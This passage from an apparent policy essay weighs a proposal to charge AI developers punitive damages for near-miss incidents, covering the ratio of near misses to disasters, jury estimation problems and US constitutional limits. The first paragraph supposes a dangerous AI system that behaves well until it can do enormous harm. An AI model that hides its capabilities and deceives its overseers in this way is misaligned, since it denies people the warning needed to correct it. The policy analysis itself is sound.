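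The method works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, the damages can account for a disaster 1,000 times larger than the most a company could insure. If there are only ten, that falls to ten times larger. If a dangerous system behaves well until it can do enormous harm, courts would have no earlier incident to punish.

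Courts would also struggle to calculate the amount. Suppose a jury had to estimate the chance that the Hugging Face intrusion would have led to a €1 trillion disaster. The charge would be €10 million if the jury put the chance at one in 100,000, and €1 billion if it put the chance at one in 1,000. No existing data could show which estimate was right.

American constitutional law is another obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be valid. Courts can consider the harm the claimant might have suffered, which helps Weil. But in 2007 the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the case, who would be most of a catastrophe's victims. Legislators could replace punitive damages with a fine. This would avoid the limits on jury awards, but a regulator would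 have to make the same uncertain estimate.

The proposal could also lead developers to remove the warning signs instead of the danger. A company that pays heavily for each near miss might train its models to avoid small, visible misconduct without finding out why it happened, or keep quiet about incidents nobody else has noticed. To discourage both, the law could require companies to report near misses confidentially, charge them less when they report promptly and fix the cause, and charge them much more when they hide one.
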